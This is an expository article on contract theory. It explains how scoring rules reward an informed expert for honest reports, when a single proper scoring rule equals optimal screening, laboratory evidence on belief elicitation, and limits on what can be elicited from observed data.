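# Scoring rules for delegated expertise: rewarding an informed agent through a single score, and when this equals optimal screening

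## What does a principal want from an expert, and what is a score?

Delegated expertise is a problem in contract theory, the part of economics that studies how one party can set terms for another who knows more or whose work it cannot observe. A principal has to make a decision but lacks the knowledge to make it well. An expert has that knowledge or can acquire it, but the principal cannot directly check what the expert knows. Often, though, the principal later observes an outcome, such as whether a project succeeds or a borrower repays, and can base the expert's pay on how the expert's report compares with that outcome. A scoring rule is a formula that turns a report and an outcome into a payment. Contract theory allows much more elaborate contracts, so economists ask how much a principal loses by relying on a scoring rule, and when the principal loses nothing. The same question arises for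 other kinds of scores, such as credit scores, which condense many facts about a person into one number.

### A funder and an adviser

Suppose a funder must approve or reject one project. Success is worth 100 to the funder, failure costs it 100, and rejection is worth nothing. The funder puts the chance of success at 40 percent, so approval has an expected value of −20 and the funder would reject on its own judgment. An adviser can study the project at a personal cost of 3.6 and get either good or bad news. The news is right four times in five, whether the project would succeed or fail. *Collusion and the Organization of Delegated Expertise* (Gromb and Martimort, 2007) solves a model with this structure, and its formulas give the payments used below.

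The *state* is the unknown fact that matters, in this example whether the project would succeed. The *prior* is the probability of success that both parties assign at the start, 0.4. The *signal* is what the adviser learns from her study, and her *posterior belief* is the probability of success she reaches by combining the signal with the prior using Bayes' rule. Good news arrives with probability 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44. The first term, 0.32, is the probability that the project would succeed and the news is good, so her posterior after good news is 0.32/0.44, about 0.73. After bad news it is 0.08/0.56, about 0.14. Approving only on good news is worth 0.32 × 100 − 0.12 × 100 = 20 to the funder before any payment. Subtracting the study's cost of 3.6 leaves a surplus of 16.4.

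### Three ways for advice to go wrong

The term "delegated expertise" goes back to Demski and Sappington's *Delegated Expertise* (1987). Ilinov, Matveenko and colleagues (2022), in *Optimally Biased Expertise*, credit them with the term and use it for an agent who is good at acquiring information, as opposed to one who already holds it. Demski and Sappington split the agent's job into a planning phase, in which the agent gathers information, and an implementation phase, in which the agent chooses. According to Clark and Reggiani (2021), in *Contracts for acquiring information*, their basic point was that problems in the first phase spread to the second. The principal cannot verify the planning, so pay comes to depend on the outcome of the decision, which is evidence about the planning. This affects which decision the agent prefers, even if carrying out a decision costs nothing.

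An adviser can fail the funder by lying, by not doing the work, or by wanting a different decision. These problems are worth separating because fixing one can cause another.

Gromb and Martimort note that a flat fee would be enough to prevent lying if the adviser already had the news and did not care what the funder did. No report would pay more than any other, so she would have no reason to misreport. The flat fee no longer works once getting the news costs her 3.6, because she can take the fee, skip the study and report whatever she likes. Economists call this moral hazard, the problem of an action that the principal cannot see.

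So the funder has to let pay depend on the report and the outcome, which can tempt the adviser to lie. Suppose it pays her 25 if she recommends the project and it succeeds, nothing if it fails, and 2 if she recommends rejection. After bad news she still gives the project one chance in seven, so recommending it earns her 3.57 on average. That is more than 2, so she recommends a project that she expects to fail. The funder must therefore pay enough for a rejection too. By Gromb and Martimort's formulas, the lowest payments that suffice are 25 for a success, 0 for a failure and 10 for a rejection. An adviser who skips the study can then collect 10 for certain, or take a 40 percent chance of 25, which is also worth 10. If she studies and reports honestly, she expects 0.32 × 25 + 0.56 × 10 = 13.6, or 10 after the cost of the study, which is just enough to make her willing to do it. In this model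 the funder doesn't have to pay extra for honesty, because an adviser who planned to give the same answer whatever she learned would not have paid for the study.

The 10 she keeps is an *information rent*, the amount an expert earns beyond her costs because of what she privately knows. She keeps it because the funder cannot charge her for a failure. This restriction is called *limited liability*, and it sets a minimum payment, usually zero.

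The remaining difficulty is that the expert may want a different decision from the principal. The expert might have a friend on the project team, or hold other views about which projects deserve money. Gromb and Martimort avoid this difficulty by assuming that the expert has no stake in the decision. *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication* (*American Economic Review*) studies an expert whose ideal action only partly agrees with the decision maker's. When such an expert only gives advice, the decision maker discounts it and loses some of its value. But disagreement can also help. Ilinov and colleagues show that a principal may do better with an expert who is less sure than the principal about the right choice, because doubt gives the expert more reason to investigate.

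Pay can create a disagreement where there was none, an effect Demski and Sappington identified. Lindbeck and Weibull (2017), in *Investment, Rational Inattention, and Delegation*, describe it as a tension between motivating the agent to learn and guiding the agent's decision afterwards. The funder's contract already creates such a disagreement. It pays the adviser 25 for a success and 10 for a rejection, so she favours approval whenever she puts the chance of success above 40 percent, but the project is worth approving only above 50 percent. This does no harm as long as her study leads her to an estimate of either 73 or 14 percent. If it led her to 45 percent, she would recommend a project the funder should reject.

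### Contracts, commitment and the revelation principle

A *contract* is a set of messages that the expert may send, together with a payment for each combination of message and state. *Buying Opinions* (Whitmeyer and Zhang, 2022) uses this definition and names Lambert (1986) and Osband (1989) as founders of the subject alongside Demski and Sappington. In the funder's case, the contract also fixes the decision that follows each message. *Commitment* means that the principal announces the contract before the expert acts and cannot revise it later. Without commitment, the funder would be tempted to withhold the 10 after hearing "reject", and an adviser who foresaw that would stop recommending rejection.

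The expert's *type* is everything she privately knows when she chooses. When the adviser reports, her type is her posterior belief. A type can include more. In *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026), the expert knows what the research costs and the principal does not. Terms are *incentive compatible* if each type does best by choosing the option the principal intended for it. The funder's terms are incentive compatible because recommending approval is worth about 18 to the adviser after good news and 3.57 after bad news, while recommending rejection is worth 10 in both cases.

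The *revelation principle*, for which Liu and Saona cite Myerson (1979), lets the principal consider only contracts in which the expert reports her type and honesty is her best policy, without losing anything. Any other contract, even one with interviews, rounds of bargaining or long questionnaires, can be replaced by one in which the expert states her type and receives what an expert of that type would have chosen under the original. If she tells the truth, she gets the same result as before. She can't gain by lying, because she would get another type's choice, which she could have made under the original contract but preferred not to. Liu and Saona add that the replacement makes the same payments in every state, so the argument also covers experts who dislike risk, and the new contract respects any floor or ceiling on payments.

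The principle depends on commitment. A separate paper, also titled *Delegated Expertise*, describes a group whose informed members report to an expert. She cannot commit to not exploiting their reports for her own gain, and in that setting the principle generally fails.

### Two meanings of "score"

A *scoring rule* is a payment formula. Write r for the probability of success that the adviser reports, and let x be 1 if the project succeeds and 0 if it fails. Liu and Saona illustrate the idea with the quadratic rule

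s(r, x) = 100[1 − (r − x)²].

An adviser who reports 0.75 receives 93.75 after a success and 43.75 after a failure. The rule is *proper* for an expert who cares only about her expected payment, meaning that an honest report maximises that payment. The funder's 25, 0 and 10 also form a scoring rule, one with only two possible reports. The principal wants to know which formula will give the expert an incentive to learn and then to report what she has learned, and how much that will cost.

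A *feature score* is one number computed from several observed features of a person, project or bid. *Scoring Strategic Agents* (Ball, 2019) gives the example of the FICO credit score, which predicts creditworthiness from features such as the length of a consumer's credit history and the share of available credit in use. In Ball's model, an intermediary commits to a formula, and a decision maker then sees the score but not the features behind it. The person being scored has private information and can distort her features at a cost, so the intermediary must choose how much weight to give each feature, knowing that people respond to the weights. The score must also satisfy *obedience*, which means that the decision maker, seeing only the score, must want to take the decision it recommends. Ball calls the formula a "scoring rule", a term that in the literature on eliciting beliefs means a payment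 for a stated belief.

### Optimal screening as the benchmark

In *screening*, the principal commits to a menu of terms from which different types of agent choose differently. *Optimal screening* is the best result the principal can reach with full commitment and any menu or mechanism. In textbook screening, the agent knows her type from the start. Szalay (2005), in *Contracts with Endogenous Information*, credits Demski and Sappington with asking how the optimal terms change when they must also motivate the agent to gather information.

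*Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) describes two other reference points, one on either side of this benchmark. In the *first best*, a principal with full information gives each type its ideal terms and leaves it no surplus. Private information usually makes this unattainable. Under *pooling*, the principal offers everyone the same contract. A menu may contain a single item, so the best menu never does worse than the best single contract. It is harder to find the cases in which the two do equally well.

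"Scoring equals screening" means that the principal does as well with the score as with the best mechanism, even if the two take different forms. The comparison is meaningful only if the score and the mechanism are subject to the same payment constraints and use the same information. The funder's problem shows how much these conditions matter. The first best is worth 16.4, but with payments of 25, 0 and 10 the funder keeps 20 − 13.6 = 6.4. The difference of 10 is the adviser's rent.

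If payments can be negative, the funder can lower each by 10, to 15 for a success, −10 for a failure and 0 for a rejection. The differences between payments stay the same, so the adviser behaves as before, but her expected pay drops to 3.6 and the funder collects the full 16.4. Whitmeyer and Zhang prove a much more general version. They show that if the expert is risk neutral and may owe the principal money, the principal can obtain any information at first-best cost. This result fails when payments have a floor of zero and the expert's outside option is poor enough. Comparing a scoring rule that obeys the floor with a menu that ignores it would therefore measure the effect of the floor, not of the scoring rule.

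The adviser's rent also depends on what the funder can observe. The funder never learns whether a rejected project would have succeeded, so, as Zermeño Vallés (2012) points out in *Essays on the Principal-Expert Problem*, an option that leads to rejection has to pay the same amount whatever the true state. If the funder could always learn the state, with the floor back at zero, it could pay 15 for correctly predicting success, 10 for correctly predicting failure, and nothing for a mistake. A guess without study would be worth 6 to the adviser either way, and honest work would leave her 0.8 × 12 − 3.6, which is also 6. Her rent would fall from 10 to 6.

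With feature scores, scoring and screening differ in whether the decision maker commits. Under screening, in Ball's sense, the decision maker commits in advance to a decision for every combination of features. Under scoring, it sees only the score and acts on it as it sees fit. Ball compares linear rules and finds that distortion destroys the least information under screening, more under scoring, and the most when the decision maker sees all the features but has no commitment.

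The question of equal value dates from the same 1987 volume of the *Journal of Accounting Research* as the field's name. In *Centralization Versus Delegation and the Value of Communication*, Reichelstein (1987) asked when a principal who delegates a decision without any communication does as well as one who uses the optimal revelation mechanism, and found that this happens only in special cases. Economists are still finding such cases. In *Brave New Data* (2026), a buyer procures evidence from an expert who already has private information, and the optimal contract pays the same discovery bonus across different reports, even though an established condition for a single contract to be optimal does not hold.

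## Why does one scoring rule make honesty pay, and why is it already a screening contract?

Suppose the expert has finished her research and now holds a belief that the principal wants her to state. Her report will depend on how it changes her expected payment, which we can show in a single graph when there are only two possible outcomes.

### Honest reports trace out a convex curve

Let p be the probability that the expert privately gives to success. As before, r is her report and x the outcome. The rule pays her s(r, 1) or s(r, 0), so she expects

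S(r, p) = p · s(r, 1) + (1 − p) · s(r, 0).

For a fixed report r, the expert's expected score is a straight line in the belief p, with height s(r, 0) at p = 0 and s(r, 1) at p = 1. Each report has its own line, and an expert with belief p picks the report whose line is highest at p.

Under a proper rule, the line for the report r = p is always the highest line at p. Its height, G(p), is what an honest expert expects to earn. G is the upper edge of a collection of straight lines, so it is convex, meaning it can run straight or bend upwards but never downwards. The line for report r meets G at r and never rises above it, so it is a tangent to G.

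The argument also works in reverse. Take any convex function G, draw a tangent at each r, and let the two ends of the tangent be the payments:

s(r, 1) = G(r) + (1 − r) · G′(r)

s(r, 0) = G(r) − r · G′(r)

Here G′(r) is the slope of the tangent at r. A convex curve never falls below its tangents, so an expert with belief p can expect at most G(p), which she gets by reporting p. If G has no straight stretches, every other report has a strictly lower expected payment and the rule is *strictly proper*. So a rule is proper exactly when the honest expert's expected payment is a convex function of her belief and the payments for each report lie on the tangent to that function at the reported belief. Li, Hartline and colleagues (2022) credit this result to McCarthy (1956) in *Optimization of Scoring Rules*, and economists usually also cite Savage (1971).

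The quadratic rule 1 − (x − r)² shows the geometry in numbers. Its expected payment simplifies to

S(r, p) = 1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)².

Only the last term depends on the report, and it is zero when r = p. An expert with belief 0.7 expects 1 − 0.21 = 0.79 if she is honest. If she reports 0.9, she loses 0.2² = 0.04 and expects 0.75. G is a convex curve that equals 1 at p = 0 and p = 1, and 0.75 at p = 0.5. Its tangent at 0.9 rises from 0.19 at p = 0 to 0.99 at p = 1. At p = 0.7 the tangent is 0.04 below the curve, which is her expected loss from reporting 0.9.

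A different convex curve gives a different proper rule. The logarithmic rule pays the logarithm of the probability the expert gave to the outcome that occurred. Frongillo and Kash (2012), in *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis*, note that an expert who reports 0 for an event that then happens receives minus infinity, so a principal whose payments have a floor cannot use the rule. The funder's payments of 25, 0 and 10 also produce a convex curve, the upper edge of the lines 25p and 10. It is flat up to p = 0.4 and then rises. Because both parts are straight, the adviser reveals only whether her belief is above or below 0.4.

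The principal gains no extra freedom in choosing a rule by knowing that only certain beliefs can occur, say 0.2 and 0.8. Frongillo and Kash prove that any rule that makes honesty optimal for those two beliefs extends to a rule that is proper for every belief between them, with the original payments unchanged.

### The rule as a price list

Instead of asking the expert for a probability, the principal could let her choose from a list of payment pairs, each with one payment for success and one for failure, because each report is a label for a pair. Under the quadratic rule, a report of 0.5 pays 0.75 whatever happens, a report of 0.7 pays 0.91 after a success and 0.51 after a failure, and a report of 0.9 pays 0.99 after a success and 0.19 after a failure.

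In pricing theory, economists call this step the *taxation principle*. A seller could ask each buyer how much she values a good, then assign her a quantity and a bill. Two buyers who receive the same quantity must face the same bill, or the one who pays more would copy the other's answer. The seller can therefore stop asking, post a price for each quantity and let buyers choose.

A scoring rule has a price schedule of this kind inside it. Write b for the difference between the payments after success and after failure, s(r, 1) − s(r, 0). The expert's expected payment is then s(r, 0) + p · b. It is as if she bought b units of a security that pays 1 after a success, with −s(r, 0) as the price. Under the quadratic rule b = 2r − 1, and a little algebra gives the price of b units as

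T(b) = (1 + b)²/4 − 1.

Each extra unit costs (1 + b)/2, which rises steadily from 0 to 1 as b goes from −1 to 1. A negative b is a bet on failure. An expert who thinks success has probability 0.7 values a unit at 0.7, so she buys until the next unit costs that much, which happens at b = 0.4. The total price at that point is −0.51, meaning she receives 0.51 for certain. She also holds a bet worth 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28, for a total of 0.79 again.

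A buyer who values each unit of an ordinary good at θ, and pays T(q) for q units, earns the largest value of θq − T(q). As a function of θ, this payoff is also the upper edge of a set of straight lines, so it is convex, and its slope is the quantity she buys. Since the slope of a convex function never falls, buyers with higher values never buy less. Myerson (1981) proved this for types described by one number, and Rochet (1985) extended the analysis to several dimensions. Li and colleagues note that Rochet's characterisation closely resembles McCarthy's.

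Frongillo and Kash capture the resemblance in a single theorem. In their model, an agent of type t reports t′ and receives a score A(t′, t). They require only that, for any fixed report, the score be a straight-line function of the true type. Honesty is then optimal exactly when there is a convex function G such that the score for each report t′, as a function of the true type, is tangent to G at t′. This is the theorem on proper scoring rules when t is a probability distribution over outcomes, and the theorem on truthful mechanisms when t is a buyer's valuation. Frongillo and Kash observe that researchers in the two fields had mostly worked separately and had repeatedly proved versions of the same result.

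Scoring and pricing share the same form, so a result about rents in pricing also applies to scoring. The slope of G at each belief is the stake b that the honest expert holds there, so G(p) equals G(0) plus the integral of the stakes from 0 to p. The principal's choice of stake for each report therefore determines how the expert's expected pay varies with her belief. After that, the principal can only raise or lower every payment by the same amount, and a floor on payments limits how far it can lower them.

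### When the best rule is the best contract

By the revelation principle, the principal can replace the best screening contract, however elaborate, with one in which the expert honestly reports her type. If her type consists only of her belief, she reports that belief, and the principal pays her an amount that depends on the report and the outcome. This payment rule is a scoring rule, and it is proper because honest reporting is optimal for her. If the original contract paid her by lottery, the principal can pay the lottery's average instead, since a risk-neutral expert is indifferent between the two. The contract may also fix a decision after each report, but an expert with no stake in the decision is indifferent to it, so the principal can choose whatever is best given the belief.

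So when the expert's belief is her only private information, the best scoring rule is the best screening contract. *Provably Efficient Algorithm for Best Scoring Rule Identification in Online Principal-Agent* (Wang, Li and Wang, 2025) applies the same step to an expert who first picks a research method and pays its cost. The principal loses nothing by searching only among proper rules, because replacing a contract with a proper rule leaves the expert's payments unchanged, and therefore her choice of method too. The principal still has to decide which convex function to use, which is hard when learning is costly.

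Each assumption matters. If an expert values money at its square root, for example, she is averse to risk. Under the quadratic rule, with a belief of 0.7, she does best by reporting about 0.65, because a report nearer the middle narrows the gap between her two possible payments. If the principal knows how she values money, it can adjust the payments so that her utility, instead of her income, follows a proper rule. If it doesn't know, her attitude to risk is a second piece of private information, and her type is no longer just a belief.

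Suppose a risk-neutral expert privately gains 0.05 from approval, and the principal approves at any report of 0.5 or more. If her belief is 0.4, reporting 0.5 lowers her expected score by only 0.01 and earns her the 0.05 gain from approval.

The principal must also be able to observe the outcome and base payment on it, and the funder never sees how a rejected project would have turned out. Chen and Kash (2011) studied an expert who reports the chances of each outcome under each possible action. Frongillo and Kash recover the proper rules for that problem from their general theorem. These rules divide the part of the payment that depends on the outcome by the probability that the principal takes the action. If the principal takes an action one time in ten, that part must be ten times as large to give the same incentive. If the principal never takes the action, the expert's beliefs about it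 cannot affect her expected payment.

### Offering several rules, before or after she learns

Letting the expert choose among two or more scoring rules gains the principal nothing if the expert already holds her belief when she chooses. If honest reporting earns her G₁(p) under one rule and G₂(p) under the other, she picks the rule with the larger value at her belief, so her payoff is the upper envelope of G₁ and G₂. The upper envelope of convex functions is convex, and its tangents are lines already available under one of the two rules. The menu is therefore equivalent to a single proper scoring rule. That rule also respects any floor that both original rules respected, because it contains no new payments.

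The result is different if the expert has to choose before she learns. For example, the menu might offer a bet that pays 1 in state 1 and nothing otherwise, or a sure payment of 0.6. She starts with a belief of 0.5 in state 1, and her research will move it to 0.2 or 0.8 with equal probability.

If she chooses after learning her belief, she takes the sure 0.6 at a belief of 0.2 and the bet, worth 0.8 to her, at a belief of 0.8. On average she earns 0.7. Letting her choose then is the same as using the single rule with G(p) equal to the larger of p and 0.6. If she must choose beforehand, the bet is worth 0.5 and she takes the sure 0.6. She therefore gains 0.1 from being able to act on what she finds out.

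It is also the most she would spend on the research, so she will study at any cost below 0.1 if she chooses late. If she chooses early, she has no reason to study, because neither item lets her use the result. The principal then pays 0.1 less on average but learns nothing.

Experts who are all alike at the start would all choose the same item from an early menu, so the principal could offer that item alone. An early menu is useful only if the experts already differ in something besides the belief they will form, such as their private cost of effort. Li and colleagues report that the principal gains by offering several rules when experts differ in this cost.

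### Menus of hypothesis tests

In the examples so far, the principal pays based on the true outcome. A drug regulator never observes whether a drug works, only how it did in a trial. *Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents* extends the convex characterisation to this case. A company privately knows the probability q that its drug is ineffective. The regulator offers a menu of contracts, each with an entry cost C, a reward R for approval, and a threshold τ. The company pays C to run the trial, and the regulator approves the drug if the trial's p-value is at most τ. The *p-value* measures how surprising the data would be if the drug did nothing, so an ineffective drug passes with probability τ. An effective drug passes with a higher probability, called the test's *power*.

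The regulator wants to use a lenient threshold for promising drugs and a strict one for doubtful drugs. It cannot observe q, so it needs a *separating* menu, from which each company picks the contract meant for it. A company's expected profit from any given contract is a straight line in q, because it is an average of the profits from an ineffective and an effective drug, weighted by q. The points above about tangents therefore apply. The paper's main theorem is that a menu separates companies exactly when the expected profit of a company that chooses as intended is a strictly convex, decreasing function of q and never falls below zero.

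Suppose G(q) = (1 − q)², and a confident company has q = 0.2 while a doubtful one has q = 0.5. Suppose also that the test has a power of 0.55 at a threshold of 0.05, and 0.74 at a threshold of 0.10. The theorem's formulas then give a strict contract with a threshold of 0.05, an entry cost of $0.35 million and a reward of $2 million, and a lenient contract with a threshold of 0.10, an entry cost of $0.89 million and a reward of $2.5 million. Each company chooses the test the regulator wanted for it, because that contract has the higher expected payoff. The confident company expects $0.64 million from the lenient contract and $0.55 million from the strict one, while the doubtful company expects $0.16 million from the lenient contract and $0.25 million from the strict one.

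These contracts amount to a scoring rule. Averaged over the possible trial results, a company that takes the lenient contract earns 0.96 if the drug works and loses 0.64 if it doesn't, while one that takes the strict contract earns 0.75 or loses 0.25. Every separating menu must induce a strictly proper scoring rule in this way. So noisy evidence can replace direct verification of the outcome if the principal knows the evidence's error rates. But the regulator controls the payments only through the test. If it must offer the same reward in every contract, at most one separating menu remains, and whether that menu exists depends on the test and on the range of companies.

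The paper also shows that the regulator can separate the companies at almost no cost. Compared with a single contract designed for the most doubtful company, the menu leaves the other companies extra profit, which the regulator can make as small as it likes. But this extra profit is exactly what a company would lose by taking the doubtful company's contract instead of its own. The smaller it is, the more the design relies on companies noticing tiny differences in expected profit.

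### Do people report honestly when they see the incentives?

Laboratory experiments suggest that such small differences are a real weakness. *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2022), the best-known test, studied the *binarised* scoring rule, which uses the quadratic formula to set the chance of winning a fixed prize rather than the size of a payment. Anyone who only wants the best chance of winning should report honestly, whatever her attitude to risk.

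In any such test, the experimenter can't see what people believe. Danz and colleagues got around this by giving participants the correct probability. A computer picked a red or a blue urn, and students at the University of Pittsburgh learned the probability of red, for example 3 in 10. They then stated the chance that the urn was red, with an $8 prize at stake. Each treatment had about 60 participants and ten rounds. Participants in every treatment read that an accurate guess gave them the best chance of winning the prize, but the treatments differed in how much participants learned about the payment formula.

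| What participants saw | False reports, all probabilities | False reports, probabilities other than 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Winning chances for every report | 41.5% | 52.8% |
| The same, plus a calculator for the overall chance | 32.5% | 39.8% |
| A verbal description of the payment method | 24.5% | 27.8% |
| No details of the payment | 21.7% | 20.3% |

People who saw the incentives misreported about twice as often as people who didn't. The errors averaged 17 percentage points and tended towards 50 percent. In another treatment, participants saw their chances of winning only after each round. Their rate of false reports rose with experience, from 21.7 percent in the first two rounds to 34.2 percent in the last two.

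A false report is tempting because of how the rule sets the chances of winning. Someone who knows that the chance of red is 80 percent wins with probability 84 percent if she reports 80 and 83 percent if she reports 70. But the screen shows her chances separately for a red urn and a blue one. Moving her report from 80 to 70 lowers her chance by 5 points if the urn is red (96 to 91) and raises it by 15 points if it is blue (36 to 51). She has to weight these changes by 0.8 and 0.2 to see that the move lowers her overall chance, and only by one point. Risk aversion does not seem to be the reason for false reports, since participants' measured attitudes to risk did not predict them.

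Danz and colleagues ran the same comparison on the quadratic rule paid in money. For probabilities other than 50 percent, 39.2 percent of reports were false when the incentives were shown and 25.6 percent when they were not. They also repeated a well-known study of gender and competition to see whether the bias could change a conclusion. Without payment details, women rated their chance of finishing first 15 percentage points lower than men who performed similarly. With the details, the gap was 4 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

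Healy and Kagel give the strongest reply in *Testing Elicitation Mechanisms via Team Chat*. They paired participants and read their chat messages for signs of deliberate misreporting. Asked for the chance of drawing red from a jar with 12 red balls out of 20, 96.6 percent of individuals answered correctly under the binarised rule with its incentives shown, compared with 92.1 percent of those shown no incentives. For a coin flip, the figures were 84.8 and 93.7 percent. Under the binarised rule, 8 of 61 teams at least once submitted a belief different from the one they had stated in the chat. Harder questions, which required updating on a signal, produced many wrong answers in every treatment, and the messages mostly showed confusion. A University of Queensland abstract for a talk by Healy adds that participants often had no precise belief to report.

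Healy and Kagel also ran a new version of the Pittsburgh comparison with adults recruited online, and concluded that the results depend on the interface. Their participants typed their answers, while those in Pittsburgh clicked on a slider, and clicking might encourage inexact reports. The studies also differed in other ways, and Healy and Kagel ask readers not to say that the original failed to replicate. Agyeah, Samad and Trujano-Ochoa (2025), in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, reanalysed the original data and confirmed systematic bias. A mistake in the original analysis is therefore unlikely, but the reanalysis can't show whether the slider caused the bias.

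Healy and Kagel also tested a linear rule, under which an honest answer can lower the chance of winning. Someone who puts the chance of red at 60 percent wins with probability 0.52 if she says 60 and 0.60 if she says 100. Even so, 89.8 percent of individuals answered 60 to the jar question. If people tell the truth under a rule that rewards lying, their truthfulness under a proper rule is weak evidence that the rule makes them honest. Laboratory participants also have no reason to want the experimenter misled, but a paid adviser may want to mislead her client.

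Healy and Kagel recommend a different format, a *price list*. Each row offers a choice between the prize if the event occurs and the prize with a stated probability, which is 1 percent in the first row, 2 percent in the second, and so on. The participant says at which row she would switch, and the computer draws one row to pay. She needs only to prefer the better option in each row, and never has to combine two winning chances in her head. The list is also a scoring rule of the kind McCarthy described. With very fine rows, a person with belief p who switches at r wins with probability rp + (1 − r²)/2, which is largest at r = p. An error lowers her chance of winning by (r − p)²/2, half as much as under the quadratic rule, so the list gives a weaker incentive to be honest even though it makes honesty easier to recognise as the best choice.

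Other researchers doubt that the incentives are worth the trouble. In a review of experimental tests, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024), in *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, conclude that the most popular methods discourage honest reports. Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, in *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online*, compared two incentive-compatible methods with simply asking, and found that the incentives demanded significantly more mental effort. Better theoretical properties did not always bring better data, according to the research network's own summary, CRC TRR 190's *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*

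Bounded payments limit how heavily a principal can punish errors. If every payment lies between 0 and 1, the stake b lies between −1 and 1, so the slope of G can rise by at most 2 over the whole range of beliefs. The faster the slope rises around a belief, the more an expert with that belief loses by a small misreport. The quadratic rule uses the full 2 and spreads it evenly, which is why an error of 10 points costs one point everywhere. To punish errors more heavily around one belief, the principal has to punish them less around others. At the extreme, it can put the entire rise at a single belief, which gives G a kink there. The expert then has a strong reason to report on the correct side of the kink, but no reason to report more precisely than that.

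## What can be learned and rewarded when the principal sees only one number?

In most of the examples so far, the outcome was a success or a failure and the expert's belief was a single probability. But projects can turn out in many ways, and the principal often sees only one number at the end, such as a year's sales or a test result. The principal can then base the expert's pay only on her report and that number, which limits what it can learn from her.

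### Paying for an average

Suppose a retailer asks an expert how many units of a new product it will sell. Let x be the number sold and m the average of x under her belief. The retailer picks a convex function G with slope G′ and pays her, for a report r,

S(r, x) = G(r) + G′(r)(x − r).

This payment is linear in x, so her expected payment depends on her belief only through its mean, m. Her expected payment is G(r) + G′(r)(m − r), the height at m of the tangent to G at r. By the same tangent argument as before, she does best by reporting m. If x can only be 0 or 1, the mean is a probability and the formula gives the proper rules of the previous section.

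With G(r) = r², the rule pays 2rx − r². An expert who expects sales of 6 (in thousands) earns 36 on average if she reports 6 and 32 if she reports 8. The retailer can add any amount that depends only on x without changing which report is best. For example, subtracting x² turns the rule into −(x − r)², a penalty for squared error. An expert who is sure sales will be 6 and one who thinks 0 and 12 are equally likely both report 6, so the retailer can't tell them apart from their reports.

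Other rules can recover more. If the penalty is the distance between r and x instead of its square, the best report is the median. Raising the report by one unit gains a unit when x is above it and loses a unit when x is below, so she stops where the two are equally likely. Penalising overestimates and underestimates at different rates gives other percentiles. Eyting and Schmidt (2019, *Belief Elicitation with Multiple Point Predictions*) ask for several such predictions at once, which identifies part of the expert's distribution. They also show how to elicit all of it with binarised scoring rules. One simple method is to ask for the chance that x falls below each of many thresholds, then pick one threshold at random and score the expert's answer for it with a quadratic rule.

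The variance is harder to elicit alone. A report that is best under two beliefs is also best under any mixture of them, because the expected payment under the mixture is a weighted average of the expected payments under the two beliefs. Suppose a rule asks only for the variance and makes truthful reporting optimal. Zero is then a best report for an expert who is sure that x is 0 and for one who is sure that it is 10. It is therefore also a best report for an expert who thinks 0 and 10 equally likely, even though the variance of that belief is 25. The principal has to ask for something else too, such as the mean.

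### Beliefs that no payment can separate

So the principal can learn everything the expert believes about x, but not everything she believes about the causes of x. Suppose there are three states, A, B and C, and a pilot study succeeds in A and B and fails in C. One expert gives the states probabilities of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, and another gives them 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. Both put the chance of success at 0.7. For any message, each expert's expected payment is 0.7 times the payment for that message after a success plus 0.3 times the payment after a failure. Any given message is therefore worth the same to both experts, so no payment rule can make them strictly prefer different messages.

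*Elicitability* (Azrieli, Chambers and colleagues, 2023) proves that a principal can strictly reward the expert for revealing the distribution of the data that her belief implies, but not for revealing any finer detail of that belief. The principal can still ask for her full belief, but she expects the same reward whether or not she reports the finer details honestly, so the slightest effort or private interest could change what she says.

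Whether this matters depends on the decision. Suppose the principal must approve or reject a project that is worth 100 in A and B and −100 in C, while rejection is worth nothing. Approval has an expected value of 40 under either expert's belief, and the principal needs to know only the chance of success. Now suppose the principal must choose between two versions of a product, one worth 100 in A only and the other worth 100 in B only. Their expected values are 60 and 10 under the first expert's belief, and 10 and 60 under the second's. The principal now needs to know which belief is right, and cannot learn this through payments based on the pilot.

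Azrieli and colleagues give a general test for whether the principal can elicit the expected difference in payoff between two decisions. It can do so if it can assign a value to each possible observation so that, in every state, the average value equals the payoff difference in that state. When there are finitely many possible observations, this is the only way. For the approval decision, the principal assigns 100 to a successful pilot and −100 to a failed one. For the two versions, the difference is 100 in A and −100 in B, but the pilot gives the same result in both states, so no values will work. Being unable to elicit the difference may not matter, however. If the project were worth 100 in A and 40 in B, the two experts would value approval at 34 and 4, and both would approve.

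More data can let the principal elicit more of what the agent believes. Azrieli and colleagues consider a drug that works for an unknown fraction θ of patients. A regulator that tests one patient can elicit only the company's mean estimate of θ. Suppose one company is sure that θ is 0.5 and another thinks 0.2 and 0.8 are equally likely. Both think a single patient has an even chance of responding. But the first company puts the chance that two patients both respond at 0.25, while the second puts it at 0.34. The difference of 0.09 is the variance of the second company's belief, so testing two patients is enough to elicit the variance. The median and the mode of θ cannot be elicited with any finite number of patients.

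In other settings, one observation is enough to elicit the expert's entire belief. Suppose an army has numbered its tanks from 1 upwards, and the principal will see the number on one tank picked at random. For the expert, the chance of seeing number k is the sum, over all fleet sizes of at least k, of the probability she gives to that size divided by the size. This exceeds the chance of seeing k + 1 by the probability she gives to there being k tanks, divided by k. The principal can therefore use her forecast of the serial number to work out the probability she gives to every fleet size. One serial number is poor evidence of how many tanks there are, but the principal can use it to reward the expert for reporting her full belief about the fleet's size. Azrieli and colleagues show that some kinds of noise make data worse for estimation without making it worse for elicitation. However, the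 principal may need a wider range of payments to keep incentives as strong with noisier data.

### What noise costs when the expert must do research

The expert in these examples already has her belief. Xia (2025), in *Expert Incentives under Partially Contractible States*, studies an expert who must first pay to learn about the state and whose reward can depend only on a noisy signal of it. For instance, a firm might hire a consultant to predict a product's profits over ten years but have to pay her after seeing one year's sales.

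For each report, the principal sets a payment for every possible signal. Averaging over the noise gives the expert an expected payment in each state, and only these expected payments affect what she chooses to learn. In the pilot example, the expected payments in A and B are always equal, so telling A from B would take effort and never raise her expected pay. Xia's main theorem is that the principal can induce a piece of research if and only if the differences in expected payments between reports can match the differences in the marginal cost of information at the beliefs the research leads to.

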